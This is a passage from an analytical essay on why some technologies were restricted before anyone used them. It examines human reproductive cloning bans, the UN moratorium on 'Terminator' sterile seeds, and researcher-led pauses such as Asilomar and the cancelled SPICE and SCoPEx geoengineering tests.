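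Steinbock thinks this was partly a political calculation. Supporters of research cloning feared losing public support unless they dissociated themselves completely from reproductive cloning. She quotes the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch and Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly, arguing that failed attempts to clone people could set back stem-cell research.

Reproductive cloning was easy to ban partly because nobody depended on it, but also because it had organised opponents who stood to gain from a ban. The biotechnology industry lost almost nothing from a ban on reproductive cloning, and the ban made research cloning look more respectable. In James Q. Wilson's terms, this is close to client politics, with the industry as the client.

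Few of these groups can have been acting only out of calculation. IAP pointed to high rates of malformation and death among newborn animal clones, and added that the ban should stay even if cloning became safe, because of ethical, social and economic objections. Scientists who sincerely held these views would have said the same things as scientists protecting their grants.

### Cloned cats and polo ponies

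Reproductive cloning of animals does have paying customers. By 2006 an American firm was selling cloned cats, and Greely wrote in 2020 that several companies were offering to clone pets or livestock. A champion polo team had played on cloned ponies for years. These markets are small, but the firms have survived, and they claim their methods keep getting safer.

Some of the strongest opponents of human cloning also wanted to protect other uses of the technology. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* quotes an American position paper that called for a total ban on human cloning, but said any such ban should explicitly leave researchers free to use cloning technology to produce animals, plants and tissues.

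The beneficiary explanation predicts that governments would ban human reproductive cloning but allow animal cloning, and so does the view that people ban what they find repugnant. A breeder can lose dozens of cloned embryos to get one foal without breaking any widely held moral rule, and a foal can't worry, as a cloned child might, that it was meant to replace someone. Animal cloning does rule out the simple explanation that governments feared the technique itself.

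### No clones where cloning was legal

In *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*, a 2007 report for the United Nations University, Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues urged governments to ban reproductive cloning worldwide and let each country decide about research cloning. By their count, as given in BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*, 50 UN members had laws against cloning and another 140 did not. Tobin expected clones to arrive soon without a worldwide ban, and told Live Science (*Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*) that it would then be "just a matter of time until cloned individuals share the planet".

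Almost twenty years later, nobody has confirmed a cloned birth in either group of countries, although Greely noted that a determined cloner could have gone to a country without a ban.

The comparison is imperfect because many of the 140 countries had no laboratory that could have attempted cloning. A country without a cloning statute may also forbid it by other means, as China has with ministerial regulations. Bans elsewhere may also discourage scientists in countries without one, because anyone who cloned a child would still need colleagues, journals and a career afterwards.

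The United States is more informative because it has the money and the scientists. The House of Representatives passed a bill against all human cloning in 2003, but the bill stalled in the Senate over research cloning, much as the treaty had at the UN. The country still had no federal ban in 2007. The federal provisions quoted in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) restrict only the use of federal money, for instance by refusing to fund the creation of embryos for research. State laws vary. According to The New Atlantis' *Appendix*, Arizona prohibited all human cloning in 2010, whereas Alabama and Alaska had no law against it.

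Anyone trying to clone a person in the United States would have faced some regulation, as Clonaid did in West Virginia. But after Clonaid moved abroad to escape the regulator, it still produced no child that anyone could verify was a clone, so in that case, at least, the law was not the main obstacle.

The number of national bans has probably risen since 2007. Burundi prohibited reproductive cloning in 2018, and Baylis and colleagues also quote prohibitions from Nigeria, Peru, Uruguay and Zambia. Zambia's minister can exempt any person from its ban. In 2004, South Africa was the only African country known to be doing cloning research, so most of the African laws probably disrupted nobody's work.

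### Was it too difficult?

For most of this period nobody knew how to clone a person. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone primate embryos and never produced a baby monkey. In 2004, as Steinbock recounts, another American team reported transferring 135 cloned monkey embryos into 25 females, and no pregnancy lasted more than a month. The bans of the late 1990s and early 2000s therefore prohibited a procedure that would almost certainly have failed.

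That changed in January 2018, when Chinese scientists reported two live monkeys from about 80 cloned embryos and six pregnancies. This is a success rate of 2.5 per cent per embryo. If human embryos did equally well, and each had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one birth from $n$ embryos would be

$$1 - 0.975^n,$$

or about 64 per cent for 40 embryos and 92 per cent for 100. The true human rate could be much lower, and someone would first have to find enough women willing to provide eggs. Even at the monkeys' rate, 100 embryos would lead to seven or eight pregnancies, of which about two-thirds would fail. No respectable doctor would attempt this. A rich and reckless cloner might, so technical difficulty explains the absence of clones much better before 2018 than since.

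Alan Colman, a scientist at one of the companies behind Dolly, disputed that cloning was as dangerous as its opponents claimed. He presented data in which 95 to 100 per cent of cloned pigs, cows and sheep that survived to birth were thriving in some studies. In Science News' *Dolly Was Lucky*, he said that most of his colleagues exaggerated how sick the animals were because they abhorred human cloning. He also cited figures in which only 8 to 12 per cent of human embryos from ordinary IVF led to a live birth.

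Steinbock notes that a safety objection holds only while cloning is unsafe, so it cannot justify the permanent ban that many opponents want. If safety had been the main reason for the bans, improvements in animal cloning would probably have led to some pressure to revisit them. There has been very little, which suggests that opponents had other objections or that hardly anyone wanted the bans lifted.

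### Who wanted a cloned child?

Large majorities of the public opposed cloning a person, but their revulsion does not explain why the minority made no serious attempt. Some people had a motive to try. Tobin told Inter Press Service that tens of millions of infertile couples might welcome cloning as a new way to have children. Greely mentions parents who have lost a child, scientists who hope to be hailed as new Galileos, and billionaires who want to live forever.

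Most people who might want cloning have a better option or would not get what they want from it. Infertile couples can often use IVF, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption. Parents who cloned a dead child would have a baby with the same DNA but a different life and personality. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge saying that no one has "really suggested any good reason for doing it". He adds that people who want to re-create themselves can have a baby in the usual way.

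In the earlier formula, $V - S$ is small for most of these people, either because the substitute is good or because the clone would disappoint them. Greely doubts that the public understands the point about personality, so it may not have deterred everyone. Greely also suggests that anyone who dreams of designing children would now rather edit an embryo's genes than copy an existing person.

Demand for reproductive cloning was therefore weak even among the people who might have gained most from it. This supports the view that the bans passed easily because nobody depended on cloning, but it also means the bans had very little to prevent.

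### Bodies for spare parts

Since 2025 a different kind of customer has emerged, one who wants cells or organs instead of a child. Opponents of cloning had long predicted this. The 2007 United Nations University report recorded their fear that organs from cloned "brain-less bodies" would be sold to the rich.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies (the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts the article). Each clone would have only enough of a brain to stay alive until its owner needed a kidney or a liver. The founder had also speculated about moving an old person's brain into a younger clone. The company, whose backers include the billionaire Tim Draper, had told *Wired* only about a plan to grow monkey "organ sacks" to replace animal testing.

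According to Silicon Canals, the magazine cited a talk by the founder at a longevity event in Boston and a 2023 letter to stakeholders that discussed "body replacement cloning". The company categorically denies the report. By August the company stated on its website that it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that this statement does not address whether the coverage was accurate.

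Even if the report is right, R3 Bio is very far from having a product. But a wealthy person with a failing liver has a much stronger reason to want a cloned body than anyone ever had to want a cloned child. Such people would be the first prospective beneficiaries of reproductive cloning with both a strong motive and a lot of money. They might not need to overturn the bans. The Council of Europe's protocol forbids creating a genetically identical "human being", and lawyers could argue for years over whether a body without a working brain is one.

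Other companies are trying to get replacement cells by methods that avoid the ban. Renewal Bio, co-founded by the biologist Jacob Hanna, hopes to obtain them from synthetic embryos, or embryo models, which scientists assemble from stem cells without an egg or sperm. *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025) reports that making one correctly takes about a hundred tries. The French biologist Denis Duboule expects that these models could soon be difficult to tell from real embryos. McKay (2026), in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*, finds that no American law specifies when a model counts as an embryo.

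Clonell Therapeutics, a South Korean company, has returned to research cloning. In its press release *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026), it claims that cells from cloned embryos could treat 34 incurable diseases, including ageing. It argues that no other treatment offers cells that are both young and a perfect match for the patient, so in its view the substitute that drew researchers away from the field after 2006 was never good enough. These are a company's claims about its own future product. Clonell also insists that it would never create a human clone, as the biotechnology industry did in 2002.

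### What the bans achieved

Cloning is a strong example of successful restriction if success means that countries adopt a ban and keep it. Around 50 countries did so within a decade of Dolly, and Australia kept its ban on reproductive cloning even when it relaxed its ban on research cloning. The presence or absence of beneficiaries explains this pattern well, if beneficiaries include organised people who expect to gain but have not yet done so. It explains less well why an international ban that nobody opposed on its merits failed to become a treaty.

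The argument that the bans prevented cloned births is weak. Until 2018 the technique would probably have failed with or without a ban, and nobody is known to have succeeded, even where cloning was legal. The bans may have deterred a few people since then, particularly serious scientists with careers to lose. But the lack of demand that made reproductive cloning easy to ban would have kept it rare anyway. A ban on cloned bodies for transplant would be a harder test of whether bans hold, because some of the people denied a transplant would be dying.

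## Did the moratorium on sterile seeds hold because nobody depended on them?

Many farmers keep part of each harvest and sow it the next year. In the late 1990s several companies were working on engineered crops that would grow normally but produce grain that would not germinate, so farmers who bought the seed could not have replanted their harvest. The official name for this is genetic use restriction technology, and opponents called it "Terminator". In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on conserving and using living things, recommended that governments not approve such seeds for the time being. No company is known to have sold any.

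Human cloning was a weak test of whether technologies are easier to ban before anyone depends on them, because so few people wanted a cloned child. Sterile seeds had no users either, but companies with patents, money and sympathetic governments expected to profit from them. If only existing users can make a ban difficult, a ban on sterile seeds should have passed easily.

### A seed that grows only once

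On 3 March 1998 the United States granted patent 5,723,765, "Control of plant gene expression", to Delta and Pine Land, a large cotton-seed company in Mississippi, and to its own Department of Agriculture. The patent covers a way to make a crop's second generation of seed fail to germinate. This is harder than making a sterile plant, because the company has to grow several generations of fertile seed before it has enough to sell, and only the seed that farmers harvest from the crop should be sterile.

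Richard Jefferson and four other experts explained the design to governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999). In the main version, engineers add three genes to the plant:

- A toxin gene can kill the embryo inside a seed. Its switch turns on only when the seed is nearly ripe, and a stretch of blocking DNA between the switch and the gene keeps the gene inactive.
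- A second gene makes an enzyme, a recombinase, that can cut out the blocking DNA.
- A third gene makes a protein, a repressor, that keeps the enzyme gene turned off.

The company then uses them as follows:

1. While it breeds and multiplies the plants, the repressor keeps the enzyme gene off. The blocking DNA stays in place and the seed is fertile.
2. Just before selling the seed, the company treats it with tetracycline, an antibiotic. The tetracycline binds to the repressor, which lets go of the enzyme gene.
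3. The enzyme cuts out the blocking DNA. The toxin gene could now work, but the seed is already ripe, so the moment when its switch turns on has passed.
4. The farmer sows the seed and it grows as usual. When the new crop's seeds ripen, the switch turns on, the toxin kills their embryos, and the farmer has grain to eat or sell but nothing to sow.

Zeneca, a British company, had patented a reverse design in which the seed would be sterile unless the company applied a chemical in every generation. The company would stop applying the chemical before selling the seed.

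A related technology, trait control, would leave the harvested seed fertile but without one valuable engineered trait. In some versions, the farmer could buy a chemical to switch the trait back on. Official documents call both trait control and seed sterility genetic use restriction, but companies and campaigners often argued about only one of them.

### Did it ever work?

Jefferson and his colleagues wrote in April 1999 that nobody had yet made any version of the sterile-seed technology work. They doubted that the Delta and Pine Land design would meet commercial standards without better methods of controlling genes. The best-known recombinases often cut only 90 to 95 per cent of their targets, so some of the seed in every bag would stay fertile.

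Even a small failure rate would have defeated the purpose of sterile seeds. Say the enzyme fails to work in 5 per cent of the seeds in a self-pollinating crop, and each seed sown yields 40 more. A farmer who sows 100 kg of the harvested grain gets plants from only 5 kg of it. But the blocking DNA in those plants is intact, so they produce 200 kg of seed, all of it fertile. After one poor season on a small plot, the farmer could stop buying seed.

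The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2004) contains a study that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) finished in 2002. The FAO reported that Zeneca's approach had worked in the laboratory but that nobody had implemented Delta and Pine Land's. American officials replied in January 2003 that Delta and Pine Land's approach had also worked, in laboratory tobacco, but that the technology was not ready for even the most preliminary field tests. The United States co-owned the patent and opposed restrictions, so it had no reason to understate the progress.

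*COP 5 Cops Out*, a press release by RAFI (2000), a Canada-based group that campaigned for small farmers, claimed that AstraZeneca, Zeneca's successor, had field-tested trait control in Britain in 1999. Even if it had, a trial of trait control would not show that seed sterility works in a field.

The expected date also slipped. In 1999 Jefferson's team thought that field trials might begin in about three years and sales in five or more. In 2002 the FAO expected working prototypes to take another five to ten years.

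### Companies and research centres back away

CGIAR, a network of public research centres that breeds crops for poor farmers, was the first to refuse the technology. On 30 October 1998 it announced that its centres would not use "any genetic systems designed to prevent seed germination" in their crops. It was concerned because poor farmers depended on saved seed, sterility might spread through pollen, and traders might sell dead seed for planting. The decision cost the centres little, since they did not rely on repeat sales for income.

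AstraZeneca was next. PANNA, an American group that campaigns against pesticides, dates its letter renouncing the technology to 24 February 1999.

Monsanto, the world's second-largest agricultural company, was a more important target. It had announced in 1998 that it would merge with Delta and Pine Land. In the summer of 1999 its directors invited Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, to address them. They expected a friendly speech, because the foundation had put more than $100m into public research on engineered crops. Vidal (1999), a journalist at the *Guardian*, reported that Conway instead lectured them for over an hour. He argued that the possible harm to farmers in poor countries outweighed any benefit from protecting the technology. He had told the press beforehand what he would say.

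On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, gave way and promised Conway that the company would not commercialise "gene protection systems that render seed sterile" (Shapiro, 1999, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*). The promise was narrower than many people thought. Vidal wrote that Monsanto would no longer pursue research, but Shapiro had promised only not to sell the product. He did not renounce trait control, on which Monsanto held patents. He said the company was not investing in it at the time and would decide whether to use it only after a public review.

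Monsanto also did not yet own any of the sterile-seed technology it was giving up, as Shapiro pointed out. He added that Delta and Pine Land's version was at least five years from the market and might never work. Delta and Pine Land had not signed the letter.

The industry remained interested in sterile seeds after the promise. According to campaigners quoted in GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*, the International Seed Federation, a trade body, published a paper in favour of the technology in 2003, and a Monsanto employee helped write it. The campaigners accused Monsanto of forgetting a pledge not to "develop" sterile seeds, which again was more than Shapiro had promised.

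### A recommendation that people called a ban

Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity took up the question in Nairobi in May 2000. RAFI reported that Kenya, India, the Philippines, Tanzania and Malawi wanted a complete ban on Terminator, but they did not get one. Instead, decision V/5 "recommends" that products with these technologies "should not be approved by Parties for field testing" until scientific data can justify a test. It also recommends that governments refuse commercial approval until they have assessed the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health.

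The decision is a voluntary moratorium. It advises governments to withhold approval until there is more evidence, but a government that ignored this advice would break no obligation and face no penalty. The decision sets no deadline, and there is no agreed way to decide when the evidence is good enough.

People soon described the paragraph in very different ways. RAFI first said that governments had failed to ban Terminator, though it also said that they had endorsed a moratorium. By 2006 campaigners were defending the paragraph as a "de facto" moratorium, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental talks, called it a ban on field testing. A spokeswoman for CropLife Canada, which represents pesticide and biotechnology companies, challenged anyone to find a moratorium in the text.

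Companies had one reasonable complaint, which was that they needed scientific data to justify a field test, but much of the relevant data could come only from the field. For example, supporters said sterile seeds would stop engineered crops from spreading into the wild. Jefferson's team thought this argument might have substantial merit, but wanted evidence from greenhouses and fields. Decision V/5 allowed greenhouse work, so companies could have begun to make their case, but not finished it.

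### Bangkok, Granada and Curitiba

Both sides then tried to improve the wording. In February 2005, at a meeting of the treaty's scientific advisers in Bangkok, governments considered an expert panel's report calling for an outright ban on field tests. Canada led a successful effort to block it. The Western Producer's *Terminator gene ban thwarted* (2005) reports that the ETC Group, formerly RAFI, accused Canada of doing "the dirty work" for seed companies. Stephen Yarrow, a Canadian official, called this a gross distortion. He said Canada accepted the 2000 wording, and that the panel's report misrepresented its consensus.

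In January 2006, Australia pushed for looser wording, according to Third World Network's *Update on the Granada Meeting* (2006), an account by campaigners. Australia demanded that negotiators remove a mention of the precautionary approach, the principle that governments may act against a serious risk before they have full proof. It dropped the demand in exchange for a reference to case-by-case risk assessment. With some help from Canada and New Zealand, it also tried to get governments to "note" or "recall" decision V/5 instead of reaffirming it, but most delegations refused.

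Campaigners feared that case-by-case assessment would let each government approve sterile seeds at home. The phrase lasted only two months. When the treaty's members met in Curitiba, Brazil, in March, farmers demonstrated and most countries opposed a proposal from Australia, Canada and New Zealand to keep the phrase. The Western Producer's *Green groups claim victory in terminator war* (2006) reports that the proposal was dropped. Meyer's *COP8 keeps de facto moratorium on terminator* reports that governments rejected the entire Granada text and reaffirmed decision V/5.

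Supporters of sterile seeds were too weak to loosen the 2000 compromise, but with their allies they could block a ban. That is much more resistance than a ban on reproductive cloning ever met, and it came from people who had not yet earned anything from sterile seeds.

### Binding laws in India and Brazil

India and Zimbabwe had effectively banned Terminator technology by 1999, according to Vidal. India's Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act of 2001 forbids officials to register any variety that contains it, and applicants must swear that theirs does not. The act also protects farmers' right to save, exchange and sell seed from their own harvest.

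Refusing to register a variety is an odd way to stop sterile seeds, because registration gives a breeder legal protection against copying and a sterile seed can't be copied anyway. Jefferson and his colleagues similarly warned that cancelling patents on the technology, without also restricting its use, might encourage more companies to use it. India's registration rule therefore works only alongside its separate system for approving engineered crops.

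Brazil's Biosafety Law of 2005 prohibits the use, sale, registration, patenting and licensing of genetic use restriction technologies, and offenders can go to prison. Brazil was already a major agricultural power, so the law denied seed companies a large potential market for these technologies.

### Farmers already had something to lose

A ban would not have taken sterile seeds away from anyone, but many farmers would have been worse off if the technology had spread. Opponents said 1.4 billion people depended on farm-saved seed. The Ban Terminator Campaign, a coalition of 500 organisations, estimated that sterile seeds would cost farmers an extra $1.2bn a year, including $85m for Canadian wheat growers.

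The $1.2bn estimate assumes that everyone who saved seed would have to buy it every year. A manager at Agricore United, a Canadian grain company, called this outrageous, since Canada grew no engineered wheat and nobody would force farmers to buy sterile varieties. The figure is best read as an upper limit on farmers' extra costs. It is also a rough upper limit on seed companies' extra sales, since farmers would be paying those companies.

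American officials made the same argument about choice in their reply to the FAO, saying that if farmers didn't want the seeds, they wouldn't buy them and companies would stop making them. This argument works well for farmers who buy from a catalogue, but less well for the poorest, who often sow grain sold as food. The FAO warned that if sterile grain reached their markets through trade or food aid, these farmers' yields could fall sharply, even though they had never chosen the technology.

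Loss aversion, which usually protects a product that people already use, here favoured the ban. Farmers already saved seed and would have experienced sterile seeds as a loss, while the companies were asking for a gain. Mancur Olson would have expected hundreds of millions of scattered farmers to stay quiet while a few companies lobbied, but the farmers had help from governments and from organisations such as RAFI. The African countries, most other developing countries and China told the Nairobi meeting that they relied heavily on agriculture and felt "very strongly" about the issue.

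The beneficiary explanation covers only the people who would lose from a ban. Predicting what happened with sterile seeds also requires counting the people who would lose from the technology. An unused technology should be easier to ban if it would take something away from a large existing group than if it would take nothing from anyone.

Some people also found sterile seeds morally repugnant, apart from any loss of income. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2002) records that an ethics panel advising the FAO unanimously described them in 2000 as "generally unethical". The panel objected to selling farmers seed whose offspring they could not use, but thought the technology might be justified to stop engineered genes from damaging wild plants, so its objection was closely tied to what farmers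 would lose.

### Other ways to make farmers buy seed

Seed companies already had several ways to get farmers to buy new seed each year. The oldest was to sell hybrids, which breeders make by crossing two inbred lines. The first generation is unusually vigorous, but seed saved from that crop yields much less, so most growers buy again. Farmers had been buying hybrid maize seed this way for decades with little controversy. The FAO suggested that they accepted it because hybrids gave them a better crop, whereas they saw sterility as a restriction with no added benefit.

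| Method | Why farmers buy new seed | Main weakness for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | Saved seed yields much less | Expensive or unavailable in many crops |
| Patents | Copying the seed is illegal | Valid only in some countries, and hard to enforce |
| Grower contracts | Farmers agree not to replant | Unpopular, and costly to police |
| Sterile seeds | Saved seed does not germinate | Unproven, and fiercely opposed |

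How much sterility would have added depends on how well the other methods worked. Suppose a farmer who saves seed buys it once every $k$ years at price $p$, and that a share $c$ of farmers keep to a contract that makes them buy every year. If sterility changed neither the price nor the number of customers, it would bring in an extra

$$p(1-c)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

per farmer per year. With no contracts and $k = 3$, that is two-thirds of the price. If 80 per cent of farmers keep to a contract, it falls to about 13 per cent, and with a good hybrid it is close to zero. (These figures are invented.) Out of this the company would have to pay for developing the technology and treating the seed.

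So companies had little to gain from sterile seeds in countries where they could enforce contracts with farmers. Jefferson's team noted that many farmers had accepted such contracts, despite the inconvenience, because they expected the engineered seed to be worth it.

But substitutes can't be the whole explanation. Companies wanted sterility most in wheat, rice, soybeans and cotton, because hybrids of these crops were poor or unavailable. They would also have gained most in countries with weak patent law, where, as the FAO noted, sterility could protect a variety without help from the courts. Many of these were poor countries whose governments were determined to keep the technology out.

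Shapiro's letter supports a limited version of this explanation. He insisted that Monsanto still needed to earn a return on its research, and he kept trait control available for that purpose. Sterile seeds were only one of several ways to earn that return, and they might not work. He would have found it much harder to promise that Monsanto would stop enforcing its patents.

### The crops Monsanto was already selling

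Monsanto had another reason to yield, because the argument over sterile seeds was causing problems for the engineered crops it already sold. European shoppers and supermarkets were turning against these crops, and some American farmers had begun to avoid them. Vidal reported that Monsanto's shares had lost 35 per cent of their value in a year when Wall Street rose 30 per cent, and that Deutsche Bank had told investors to sell.

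We can't know how much of that fall was due to Terminator, because investors were worried about engineered food in general. But observers at the time did see a connection. In Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999), some experts suggested that Monsanto had acted because it feared American farmers would return to ordinary seed. Analysts quoted in The Western Producer's *No terminator gene* thought the company was wise to back away. Shapiro wrote that he had listened to Monsanto's "very important grower constituency".

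Monsanto's existing business therefore made it less willing to defend sterile seeds. The biotechnology industry similarly supported a ban on reproductive cloning to protect research cloning. In both cases, companies gave up a product they did not have in order to protect one they valued more.

The choice was easy in 1999 because Monsanto was weighing that year's sales against a product that was at least five years away and might fail. If it had already been earning hundreds of millions of dollars from sterile cotton, with farmers and breeders organised around annual purchases, Conway's speech would probably have had less effect. The beneficiary explanation is most convincing here because Monsanto gave up no current revenue by making the promise.

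### Why were there none in the United States?

The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the moratorium in decision V/5 did not apply to it. Its government co-owned the most famous sterile-seed patent and warned other countries against "unwarranted restrictions" on research. Yet Delta and Pine Land never sold sterile seeds to American cotton growers, which suggests that something other than the moratorium kept them off the market.

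The simplest explanation for why the moratorium held in its early years is that the seeds didn't work. American officials still considered the technology unready for field tests in 2003, so the moratorium can't have prevented much before then.

Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation for the two decades since then. In 1999 Jefferson's team expected much more precise methods of altering plant genes within three to seven years, and breeders now have such methods. More likely, American companies had too little reason to continue. Patents and contracts gave them much of the protection at home that sterile seeds would have, and any company that launched a sterile crop risked reviving the controversy of 1999.

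The moratorium and other countries' laws may still have discouraged American companies without binding them. Developing a sterile soybean costs about as much for one country as for fifty, so a company that can't sell it in Brazil or India has to recover the whole cost elsewhere. The effect would be largest for crops such as rice, whose potential customers are mostly abroad, and smallest for seed that a company could sell profitably in the United States alone.

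### The moratorium in 2026

Decision V/5 is still in place. The treaty's members reaffirmed its key paragraph in 2002, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Agricultural biological diversity*, and again in Curitiba in 2006. In 2002 they also asked governments to address concerns about the technology and to consider whether they need national rules, and the treaty's database still marked both requests as active in 2026. No later attempt to loosen the moratorium appears to have got as far as the one in Curitiba.

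Nobody has challenged the moratorium recently, but that is little evidence of how it would fare against a company with a working product. Pressure could come from growers of crops that make drugs or industrial chemicals, who would want to keep those crops out of the food supply. Yarrow, the Canadian official, said in 2005 that one could call sterile seed "the golden dream" for that purpose. Campaigners replied that such plants would still release pollen and that the genetic switch might fail.

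The argument over who controls seed has moved to patents. A company that can patent a new variety has less reason to make it sterile. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants and rejected amendments that would have curbed patents on seeds.

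## What happens when researchers are the only people with a stake?

When a technology is very new, the researchers working on it may be the only people who would lose much from a ban. They are few, and their careers, laboratories and grants are at stake. By Mancur Olson's reasoning, this should make them good at resisting a ban, as the stem-cell scientists who defended research cloning were.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, expects researchers to be easier to control than companies. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* he argues that society can manage the dangers of research fairly well even when nobody understands them. Governments pay for much of the work, so they can attach conditions to a grant or stop paying. Researchers are used to proposal reviews and already follow detailed rules on experiments with human subjects. Even privately funded researchers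 tend to follow the lead of public agencies. People in a small field also know one another, so they can argue about a danger in technical detail and without much inflammatory rhetoric.

If Parson is right, a ban can succeed even though it hurts people who already benefit from the technology, because those people depend on the government that imposes the ban. A company with paying customers is in a much stronger position to resist a ban.

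Parson gives three examples: early genetic engineering, experiments that made lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders, which a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Experts studied the dangers each time. The flu experiments were still under a funding moratorium when he wrote, but the other research went ahead and nothing terrible happened. He admits that this may have been luck, and that the expert assessments may have been little more than a ritual. The controls in his examples were also fairly mild, because none of these researchers had to abandon their field for good.

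### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1974, soon after the first such experiments, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, because a modified microbe might escape and spread. No law required anyone to comply. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

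Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion piece, points out that Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who called for caution, were all pioneers of the technique. They had more to lose than almost anyone from a long ban, but the moratorium covered only some experiments and they expected it to end. It also protected them from one another, because a scientist who stops work alone may see a rival publish first, while nobody gets ahead if everyone stops.

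Berg's group asked only for a temporary pause. Scientists who had just built careers on recombinant DNA would have had far more reason to fight a permanent ban.

### Two cancelled geoengineering tests

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1tn to $10tn a year and cost $1bn to $10bn. But the benefits would be spread across most of the world, and it is hard to see who could charge for them. No company had much reason to defend the first field tests, so the university researchers who planned them were largely on their own.

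SPICE, a British project, planned to test equipment in 2011 by spraying water from a hose held up by a balloon. The team postponed the test within about two weeks of announcing it, partly because they expected campaigners to object, Charlie Harrison writes in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. The day the team postponed the test, the ETC Group, which also campaigned against sterile seeds, published an open letter opposing it that more than 50 organisations eventually signed. The team cancelled the test the following spring.

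Matthew Watson, who led the SPICE geoengineering project, cited a conflict of interest when he cancelled its balloon experiment, because several engineers on the project had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon. They were the only people with a possible commercial stake in the experiment, and that stake made it harder to defend.

SCoPEx, at Harvard, was more ambitious. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the researchers wanted to release between 100 g and 2 kg of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, from a high-altitude balloon and observe how they spread. They first planned a trial flight in June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden. *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* describes this as a test of steering, power and communications, without particles or equipment to release them.

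The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, objected anyway, together with Swedish environmental groups. The council warned in its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that the technology "entails risks of catastrophic consequences" and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society. A balloon without particles was unlikely to hurt anyone in Kiruna, but the objectors were worried about where the research might lead and who was making the decisions.

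### When SCoPEx ended, and why

Accounts disagree about when the next events happened. Harrison dates the Saami Council's letter to February 2022 and says that Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold until 2022 about a month later, when it would already have been 2022. Documents from the time place these events a year earlier. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight* (2021) is dated 8 February 2021. The same campaign site reported the Saami Council's letter on 16 March, in *Saami Council requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* (2021).

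On 31 March the Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, called off the flight "in agreement with Harvard", as The Harvard Crimson (2021) quotes it. Harvard's committee recommended that the researchers talk to people in Sweden before doing any SCoPEx research there. The news report *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) says the committee expected this to delay the launch until 2022. SRM360 says that the Swedish government cancelled the experiment, perhaps because the state owns the space corporation.

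The project lasted three more years. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, a Harvard statement, Shaw and Stock say the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024 Frank Keutsch, who led the project, announced that he was no longer pursuing it. A former chair of the committee writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the research team made the decision.

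Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 for SPICE. These are one person's judgements after a few hours' work on each case. He bases the SCoPEx estimate largely on timing, and the corrected dates still support it, because the flight was called off within weeks of the letter. But the estimate is more convincing for the 2021 flight than for the whole project.

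The two can be far apart. Suppose that protest raised the chance of losing the flight from 40 to 90 per cent. Suppose also that the researchers had a 60 per cent chance of later giving up the project if they lost the flight, and a 30 per cent chance if it went ahead. (All these figures are invented.) Then protest raised the chance that they would give up the project by

$$(0.9 - 0.4) \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.15,$$

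or 15 percentage points, compared with 50 for the flight. The effect would be larger if the protests also wore the researchers down in other ways.

### What the geoengineers kept

Keutsch's team lost several years of preparation and an experiment they had once hoped to begin in 2018, but they can still work in their field. Harvard's solar geoengineering programme continues, and the university expects to reuse the balloon platform for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

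Some opponents wanted to end the field altogether. After the 2021 decision, Johanna Sandahl, president of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, called for "a global permanent stop". In Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, she cited what she called a de facto moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty that also covers sterile seeds. Harrison found no formal moratorium on field experiments in 2023, though he thought hostility had produced an informal one among universities.

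Much of that hostility came from other scientists. AI Impacts reports that only a minority of climate scientists support geoengineering research, and suspects that campaigners would have found it harder to succeed if the profession had supported it. The German newspaper FAZ (2024) reports that more than 400 researchers and environmentalists signed an open letter against such interventions in 2023.

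Colleagues' opinions mattered, as Parson would expect, but opinions in a small field can change quickly. According to AI Impacts, geoengineering was a taboo subject until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. An informal restriction that depends on a few respected scientists may end when one of them changes their mind.

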